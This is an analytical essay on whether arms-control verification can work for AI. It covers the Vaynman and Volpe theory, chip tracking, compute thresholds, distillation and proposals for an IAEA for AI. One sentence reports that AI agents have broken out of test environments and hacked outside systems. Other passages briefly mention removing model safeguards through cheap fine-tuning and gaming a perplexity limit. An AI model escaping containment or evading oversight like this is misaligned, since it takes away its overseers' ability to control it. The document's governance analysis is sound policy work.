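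| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | **Permissive zone.** States can check from a distance, and inspections would reveal little else. Example: long-range rockets since 1970. Agreements in 2 of 2 episodes. | **Detection problem.** Inspectors must look closely, but they learn little else. Example: nuclear technology. Agreements in 3 of 6. |
| **Many uses** | **Disclosure problem.** Inspections would reveal a lot, but states can limit them or do without. Example: warships. Agreements in 16 of 16. | **Dead zone.** Inspectors must look closely and would learn a great deal else. Example: cyber weapons. Agreements in 1 of 5. |

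The military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. American intelligence had found that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the two sides had put their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles in the SALT talks.

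Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses relied on satellites. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans said it was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose information at "an unacceptable risk".

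### Why nuclear inspections were tolerable

Nuclear technology scores low on all four measures of distinguishability, because a weapons programme can look like a civilian one until its last stage. A 1963 US intelligence estimate called the early part of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1967 a US official observed that outsiders could often find a nuclear plant but could not usually tell what went on inside it. Without safeguards, the NPT would therefore have been worth little in many countries.

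Governments could accept inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about anything else. Fission has only a few uses, mainly electricity, explosives and radioisotopes, and its facilities are expensive and usually isolated. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but the secrets they feared losing were nuclear ones. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany had no bomb. According to the Vaynman and Volpe appendix, President Lyndon Johnson offered to put American civilian plants under the same inspections to ease suspicions about industrial espionage.

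This account explains the success of the NPT in 1968 better than the failure of the Baruch plan in 1946. Vaynman and Volpe give nuclear technology the same scores for the whole period from 1945 to 2020. If anything, fission was more isolated from civilian industry in 1946, when there were no commercial power stations. By 1968 the superpowers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries, and the NPT did not oblige them to open their own weapons plants to inspection.

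Iran's recent behaviour shows another limit. Even if inspections reveal only the nuclear programme, that does little to reassure a government whose enemies want to bomb that programme.

### Drones before and after 2006

Until about 2006, military drones were easy to recognise, mostly because hardly any civilian ones existed. The American Predator could circle for hours with a payload and depended on forward bases and special data links. Hobbyists flew radio-controlled aircraft, but one carrying a crude explosive would have made a poor weapon. Vaynman and Volpe put drones from 1982 to 2006 in the disclosure cell, because armed forces used them widely and companies did not. The MTCR fits that cell, since its members relied on their own information and sent no inspectors.

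In 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence. Companies then invested heavily, and drones spread through farming, construction and logistics. Military and civilian models increasingly shared parts, some were identical, and either kind could be converted to the other use. Also in 2006, American agencies removed the weapons and advanced sensors from a Predator design and used it for disaster relief and surveillance within the United States. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place drones in the dead zone from 2006 onward.

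That date is only a rough marker, because drones vary widely. A Reaper is still easy to tell from a farmer's drone, and it needs a runway and a trained crew. A small quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) is much harder to classify. The dataset gives all drones one score, but violations of an agreement covering only the largest drones might be much easier to detect.

Vaynman and Volpe use a drone factory to explain the dead zone. If two rivals banned armed drones but allowed civilian ones, an inspector at an agricultural drone factory would have to check that it was not secretly making armed ones. The inspector would probably have to walk the assembly line, look for weapon mounts and their wiring, examine the control software, and compare the number of drones built with the number delivered.

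The same visit would show how many drones the country could build in a war and which machines and suppliers it depended on. An enemy could use this to choose what to bomb or sabotage. The inspector might also learn how the company designs its power systems, which would interest a foreign competitor. For the smallest drones, the inspector might not even be able to answer the original question, because soldiers can attach the explosive long after the drone leaves the factory.

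The example explains well why a ban would be hard to verify, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why states did not accept limits on drones. The appendix cites the MTCR disputes of 2017 and 2020, neither of which was about inspectors. It also mentions failed proposals to limit other kinds of drones, but describes no talks that broke down over access to factories. The satellite talks provide much better evidence, because the negotiators themselves complained about verification.

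### Testing the theory on 29 episodes

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a platform for one, since the industrial revolution. They left out components, such as semiconductors, and technologies that only support or improve weapons. This gave them 24 technologies, and they split five of these (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology) into two periods each because the technology had changed enough, for a total of 29 episodes.

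For each episode, they scored distinguishability as high or low, and scored military and civilian integration separately. Their codebook lists questions but has no formula for combining the answers, so the researcher decides which attributes matter most. They then looked for agreements and for signs in the historical record that detection or disclosure had caused trouble.

They found strong support for the theory in 23 episodes and moderate support in one, and rated the other five neutral, so none counted against it. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Of the 29 episodes, 22 had agreements, and if these had been scattered at random, a group of five episodes would have included at most one of them only about 0.7 per cent of the time.

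That calculation assumes the coding is correct, however, and the people who proposed the theory also did the coding. Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons are the most doubtful cases. They have the same scores: hard to distinguish, low military integration and high civilian integration. But Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons in the detection cell, where they expect inspections, and biological weapons in the dead zone, where they expect failure. Each placement matches what happened, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspection system and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. The match is less persuasive, though, because the scores alone did not determine the placements.

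Counting motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone is also questionable, because the dataset records no attempt to limit them. The two researchers excluded semiconductors partly because states had little to gain from limiting them, and the same seems true of lorries. If chemical weapons were moved to the dead zone and motor vehicles were dropped from the dataset, two of the five dead-zone episodes would have agreements. The pattern would remain but be much weaker, and a result that low would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

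The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent for inspecting AI. The chemical industry is part of almost every modern economy, and chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but governments still agreed on a system. That system has not been fully tried, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has ever used the convention's "challenge inspections", which let one member demand a search of another's site.

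The absence of a treaty is also weak evidence by itself. CNAS (2022) describes arms control as the exception and says states usually compete in military technology without it. The 22 agreements in the dataset make arms control look more common, partly because Vaynman and Volpe count many kinds of limit, including export rules. In three of the 16 disclosure episodes, the victors of a war imposed the limits on the losers.

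Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that politics affects arms control, but they hold it constant to isolate the effect of technology. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but 29 episodes are too few to hold much constant in practice. The theory seems more useful for identifying what negotiators will find difficult than for forecasting whether they will succeed.

### AI in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall well within the dead zone, because its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and it is widely used. In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed when applied to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. Inspectors would probably need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the owner uses the model, which are what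 companies and armed forces most want to keep secret.

They also think AI will make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could pass for an ordinary one. They also suggest that retraining a civilian system's software for military work might take hours, while earlier conversions took months.

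AI is mainly an enabling technology, and Vaynman and Volpe left enabling technologies out of their 2023 dataset, so applying their argument to AI goes beyond what they tested. In the appendix, they say that high-performance computers would have scored as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. But they excluded such cases because states had little interest in restraining them, so the lack of treaties is weak evidence of what would happen if governments badly wanted to limit AI.

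Their 2023 article suggests regulating how states use AI rather than what AI they possess. This needs much less inspection, but other states can respond only after the damage is done. That might be acceptable for a small cyberattack, but it would be a poor way to deal with an engineered pathogen or an AI system that nobody could stop.

By 2025 they had a more ambitious idea, which they call an AI cartel. A small group of leading states and companies would agree on standards that keep military AI recognisable. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and record their reasoning so that people can audit it. Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the rules, much as nuclear suppliers require safeguards.

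They prefer a cartel to control by one or two governments because AI expertise is widely spread and private firms lead its development. They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and can insist on certified products. Companies may also join to avoid being shut out of a market. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also lower the cost of compliance. For example, they provide customs checks for the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds.

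The cartel's markings would be useful among states that wanted to be believed, but less so against a state that wanted to cheat, because it could run an unmarked copy of a civilian model on a military computer. To catch it, inspectors would have to examine unmarked systems too, which brings back the original problem. Vaynman and Volpe cite missile silos as evidence that policy can make a weapon recognisable. But governments had a military reason to accept this, since they built silos to protect their missiles from attack, and a watermark offers no such benefit.

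In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe add that the proposal would work only if no country could keep a secret lead for long, cheating could bring only a limited advantage, the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals, and the rules did not expose sensitive company information. Many of the people most worried about AGI doubt that the first three conditions would hold. Even if they did, marking military systems would not stop criminals from misusing a civilian model or people from losing control of one.

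### Kinetic and non-kinetic technologies

Dumbacher is also pessimistic about treaties, but for a different reason. Dumbacher distinguishes kinetic technologies, which do physical damage directly, from non-kinetic ones, which are information technologies, including AGI. The harm from non-kinetic technologies is hard to see and their uses are ambiguous, so leaders feel less urgency about controlling them. Dumbacher therefore thinks norms and regulation are more likely than arms control for AGI.

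Dumbacher lists six kinetic technologies and three non-kinetic ones. Several also appear in Vaynman and Volpe's dataset, so readers can compare the two classifications.

| Technology | Vaynman and Volpe | Dumbacher | Main international controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Detection problem | Kinetic | Binding treaty with inspections |
| Chemical weapons | Detection problem | Kinetic | Binding treaty with inspections |
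| Biological weapons | Dead zone since 1953 | Kinetic | Binding treaty without inspections |
| Drones and autonomous weapons | Dead zone since 2006 | Kinetic | Voluntary export rules and a political declaration |
| Cyber weapons | Dead zone | Non-kinetic | Voluntary norms |

Drones are the clearest problem for Dumbacher's division, because neither the political declaration nor the MTCR, which Dumbacher does not list, is binding. Vaynman and Volpe's theory fits drones and biological weapons better, because it predicts weak controls on both. But their placement of biological weapons is doubtful, which makes the theory's success with those weapons less impressive.

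The radio spectrum, which Dumbacher places in the non-kinetic group, is also an exception, since the radio regulations of the International Telecommunication Union are a binding treaty. States accept them because everyone's radios work better without interference, and the rules largely exempt military radio. This suggests that governments will accept firm rules on an information technology when they all gain from coordination, which is easier than giving up a weapon.

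The boundary between the groups is also unclear. Dumbacher mentions Stuxnet, a cyber operation that used software to disrupt Iran's centrifuges. An AGI connected to laboratories or weapons could also disrupt physical machines, on a larger scale. If it did, leaders might feel the urgency that Dumbacher thinks is missing, but inspectors would still face the problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

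### Inspecting chips instead of models

The dead-zone argument is strongest if inspectors must look inside the models. Several proposals would have them monitor the chips instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would gather the vast majority of AI chips in monitored facilities, and says intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that energy use, construction and supply chains would make a superintelligence project hard to hide. Like an enrichment plant, a large data centre is at least a physical object that outsiders can find.

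That helps with detection more than with disclosure. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute. To check a run, a monitor might ask how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Unlike a nuclear plant, a single cluster may serve paying customers, scientists, spies and soldiers.

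Software that can detect a forbidden training run can also reveal a laboratory's research schedule, and future software may extract more from the same stored records. Daley therefore expects governments to share less as monitoring tools improve. Their rivals would then be less sure of compliance and would ask for more access. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only proof of compliance and let the inspected country check that they reveal nothing else, but says it is still conjecture whether such systems can work against a hostile state.

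Whether rival countries can reach an agreement could depend on how much they value the secrets that monitoring would reveal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two such countries. In its main example, a voluntary pause is worth the cost of monitoring to both sides for almost 19 months. After that, growing compute would let a country that cheated advance too quickly. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause would not be worth starting. Gan's figure for monitoring costs leaves out the secrets revealed. If each government valued those secrets as much as it spent on monitoring, and the model treated their loss as an ordinary cost, there would be no voluntary pause in that example.

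## Whether AI chips can be controlled as nuclear material is

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, but only computing power comes from a scarce manufactured product. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are therefore the best point at which to control AI. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, and outsiders can find the buildings that house them, which need heavy power and cooling equipment. Whoever holds a chip can stop others using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. Very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

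Sastry and colleagues compare producing AI models with processing uranium. Mines and enrichment plants turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material, much as chip factories and data centres turn raw materials into models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and officials can measure their progress. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, whereas between 6 and 59 companies make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

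The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is inexact, since a chip does the processing, which makes it more like a centrifuge than like uranium. The difference matters for enforcement because a state that diverts 25 kg of uranium-235 has enough for roughly one bomb, while someone who hides a cluster of chips can train one model after another on it.

### From the factory to the training run

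*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement. A GPU is the type of chip most AI developers use. The proposals rely mainly on controlling hardware, so inspectors would have to track new chips from the factory, find the ones already in circulation and check what their owners do with them.

AI chips are easiest to control at production, which depends on TSMC, ASML and the only three companies that make the fast memory these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow every new chip to an approved data centre, and could halt production at any factory they could not track. They also consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. Nuclear inspectors have a harder task because centrifuge plants are much easier to hide.

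Exporting governments would then license sales and check that the chips stayed where the buyer had promised to keep them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates several ways of doing this. An auditor can direct a live video tour of a data centre, which is fairly established but intrusive. A newer and much less intrusive method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 km from the server. Governments could test these methods on exports now and use them later to verify a wider agreement.

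In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global registry of where each chip is and who owns it, with checks on the identity of buyers. They also propose that manufacturers build limits into the hardware, so that a chip stops working above a set amount of computing or when its licence runs out. Uranium cannot be made to stop working in this way. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

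The registry would start with large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can help to find the larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. An owner who tried to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. However,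 the 10 MW figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Declared data centres are much easier to inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers inspections feasible already, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could add cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they could also restrict the connections between chips, so that owners could run existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Verifying that a chip has no power is fairly easy, but the owner then loses all the income from it.

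Developers would also have to declare large training runs. They could keep copies of a model from different stages of its training, and inspectors could repeat a short stretch of that training to see whether they got the same result. How much checking is enough would remain a political decision. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspections.

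The proposals would ban training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations, but their limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵, and two other proposals would ban those above 10²⁷.

The lower limits would be hard to enforce. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its top speed, a thousand of them could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, at a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 10,000 chips nearly eight years, so a ban at that level would be far easier to verify, but it would permit much more capable models.

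### How chips and models differ from uranium

Weapons-grade uranium has very few civilian uses, but AI chips run search engines, drug research and customer service, so a government that restricts them also restricts its own economy. Inspectors also face the secrecy problem that puts AI in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

Chips also emit no radiation. Customs officers can use detectors to find nuclear material in a container, and IAEA inspectors can find traces of it in dust. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of arms inspectors who distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons. A smuggled chip looks like ordinary electronics, and a dust sample would not show what model somebody had trained on it.

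The most important difference from nuclear material is that a trained model is a file. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Thieves who copied a model's weights would not need a training cluster.

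Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. He points out that a government could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to convince its rivals that it had. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare its stock of uranium with its production records, but they could not make a similar check for copies of a model. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models, because containing them afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters of chips.

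Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and can't recall them afterwards. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious parallel to this in nuclear history. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because a state still needs fissile material, whereas published weights let a moderately skilled person skip the most expensive step. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards with some further training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best closed model only 3.3 per cent ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. That lag at least gives governments some warning of what will soon be public.

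A company can also benefit from a rival's model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the computing.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers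 to use it to build competing models. The more serious problem for export controls is practical, because a company without the best chips can still learn from models that its rivals trained on them, and those rivals have to sell access to the models to make money. Nuclear suppliers never had this problem, because buying electricity from a reactor does not help the buyer build one.

### Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

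Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, because developers find better algorithms and better training data. Suppose it halves every *d* months. A capability that needs *C* operations today will, after *t* months, need

*C* × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

A regulator who bans runs above *C* will therefore soon be permitting runs that produce the capability the ban was meant to prevent.

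Anson Ho's personal best guess, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* for Epoch AI, is that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, which would make the halving time, *d*, about 3.6 months. Ho's 80 per cent range is twofold to fiftyfold a year, which puts *d* between 12 months and about 2.1. An older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, was 8.4 months, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses it as one of its measures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts *d* at two months.

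The table shows how long the draft treaty's fixed thresholds would continue to cover a hypothetical dangerous capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today, ten times the treaty's limit.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time (*d*) | Falls to the ban threshold (10²⁴) after | Falls to the monitoring threshold (10²²) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 40 months | 10 years |
| 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 28 months | 7 years |
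| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 7 months | 21 months |

If the tenfold estimate is right, after three years someone could train the model on 15 H100s in less than three weeks. The draft treaty starts monitoring clusters at about 16 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. If the compute needed for a given capability also fell tenfold a year, the cost of training a model with that capability would fall about fifteenfold a year. A capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost less than $7 million next year and about $450,000 the year after.

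These figures are very uncertain. Ho notes that the error bars on published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. Some of the measured progress may also come from methods that help large runs most. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern is general, small unmonitored runs would improve more slowly than the table suggests. A ban on training stronger models would also slow any progress that comes from distilling them.

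Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. Daley points out that a threshold on training does not cover this.

Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel track how much compute it takes to reach a given level of performance, and they note that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. But each reduction extends the rules to more sites, including smaller ones, which are the hardest to find. Barnett would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and suggests interviewing researchers regularly to check compliance. These measures would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and would work badly once AI systems did much of the research.

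Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute can affect when a capability spreads and who gets it first, though they may not determine whether it spreads. Governments could use the delay to prepare defences. Delay seems a more realistic goal than permanent denial, at least if the tenfold estimate is anywhere near right.

### American chip controls on China

The United States has tried to control one part of this chain on a large scale. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips above certain processing and connection speeds. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower connections, much as Chinese manufacturers had designed drones to fall just below the MTCR's payload limit. The US government tightened the rule a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Klyman and Piliero describe the company's conduct as repeated circumvention, though it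 was largely following the rules as written.

American policy then changed several times. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again. In December President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing speed, if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department adopted case-by-case licensing for such chips in January 2026. Sastry and colleagues had warned that export controls would encourage the development of an advanced chip industry without American inputs. Alternating between blocking and allowing sales keeps that incentive while losing some of the benefit of blocking them.

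Smuggling has weakened the controls too. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because so little was being tracked. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them relabelled with the name of a fake company. Barnett worries that smuggling today could make a later agreement harder to verify, because smuggled chips lack the sales records investigators use to trace others.

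Even so, the controls have probably kept China short of chips. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million chips to China, less than 6 per cent of the world total, though that count may omit smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. Stanford HAI reports ratings from the Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 54-point lead over Alibaba means voters would choose its answer about 58 per cent of the time. Voters mostly judge short exchanges, so the American lead may be larger on long and difficult tasks.

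An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Better training methods also spread between countries through published research. Chip shortages still limit how many copies of a model a company can run at once, which matters a lot for AI systems that work in large teams. The controls seem to have worked somewhat like the supplier controls that Khan's customers faced, in that they raised costs and caused delays without stopping a determined state.

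### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that projects to build superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA. Under their proposal, an international authority would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and restrict the systems' use. Guterres supported the idea the following month.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that inspections like the IAEA's would not work for AI, because bomb makers need special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is software with uses everywhere. They also said there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and thought that fear of such a risk distracted attention from harms that people, especially ethnic minorities and those in developing countries, were already suffering.

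The point about evidence was stronger in 2023. AI agents have since broken out of test environments and hacked into outside systems, although nothing close to a catastrophe has followed. The technical objection applies well to finished models but less well to training, which needs scarce equipment, as Afina and Lewis mention only briefly. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can use chips to limit who builds the most advanced models, but think it next to impossible to stop a model from spreading or being misused once it exists.

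Both pairs of critics suggest other precedents. Afina and Lewis would have regulators approve AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and would model an international body on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence. Klyman and Piliero prefer rules about conduct. They suggest that governments could give notice of large training runs, much as the Soviet-American Incidents at Sea Agreement requires each side to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They also cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations.

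Governments would accept such measures more readily than inspections, but American officials accused China of breaking the 2015 pledge within about three years. A climate-style panel would not find a hidden training run either. These bodies could do other useful work alongside an inspectorate but could not replace one.

An IAEA for AI could plausibly count chips and inspect large data centres, but it could do little about small clusters or models already in circulation. It would also have to offer members something in return, as the NPT does. Hatz describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", in which states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold chips from countries that stayed out. The sharing would have to be generous, because a country would lose far more by giving up frontier AI than by giving up the bomb.

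Time may be an even greater difficulty. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and its inspectors gained wider powers only after the discoveries in Iraq. At the rates in the table, a compute threshold would become useless long before an AI agency developing that slowly gained comparable powers.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be much faster than the NPT negotiations, which took about three years even with the support of both superpowers.

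A smaller group had already made a voluntary commitment on 9 November, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could be useful, but an agreement without the United States and China can't do much to limit training, because those two countries control more than two thirds of the compute needed to build advanced models, according to Klyman and Piliero.

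OpenAI has proposed limiting AI capability directly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits with a shared measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would revise the limits over time and would need adequate safeguards before each increase. Altman and Brockman still consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

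Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each word that actually came next. For a passage of *N* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*)

If a model gave every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. A better model has a lower score. A limit on perplexity is attractive because it applies to the finished model, not to the compute used to train it, so more efficient training would not make the limit obsolete in the way the table describes.

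Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable.

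This is a serious objection, because the most capable systems are now agents that carry out tasks. The limit would also be hard to verify between rival countries. An outside tester would need access to each company's best unreleased model, which raises the same fears about secrets as inspecting a data centre. A government that trained a model in secret would not submit it for testing, so inspectors would still have to know where the chips were.

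## How safety licensing changed nuclear power, and what it cost

OpenAI's proposal depends on someone judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Nuclear regulators have made similar judgements since the 1950s. A company that wants to run a power reactor must first persuade a national agency that the plant is safe, and the agency can refuse a licence or later order the plant to shut down. Licensing is separate from the IAEA's weapons inspections, although the IAEA also publishes safety standards.

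In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission at first both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 and gave licensing to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An applicant must describe the reactor, the earthquakes and floods that could strike the site, the operators' training and the plan for evacuating nearby residents. NRC staff review the application, and an independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives its own advice.

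### Pass-or-fail tests and probabilities

Regulators combine pass-or-fail tests with estimates of probability, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains. In a pass-or-fail test, engineers assume that a severe but believable accident, such as a sudden break in a cooling pipe, happens at the same time as the worst single failure of a safety system. They must then show that emergency cooling would still protect the reactor core, but they don't have to estimate how often pipes break.

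Designers also put several barriers between the radioactive material and the public. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the core, and in most plants a thick containment building surrounds the vessel. Backup cooling systems and evacuation plans are there in case the barriers fail, and engineers call the whole arrangement defence in depth.

In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers try to identify every plausible accident and estimate how often each would happen. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and emergency cooling fails one time in 100. That sequence would damage the core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Engineers add up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences to get the plant's core damage frequency. They then estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

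Multiplying the failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent or the engineers account for any link between them. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 would both fail by coincidence one time in 10,000, but a single flood could disable both.

The US government published the first large assessment of reactor accident probabilities, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Such assessments became much more influential after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which several equipment failures and human errors combined in a way the older tests had not covered. The NRC still does not license plants on these estimates alone. It uses them mainly to find weak points and to judge proposed changes, since many errors cancel out when engineers compare a plant with a modified version of itself.

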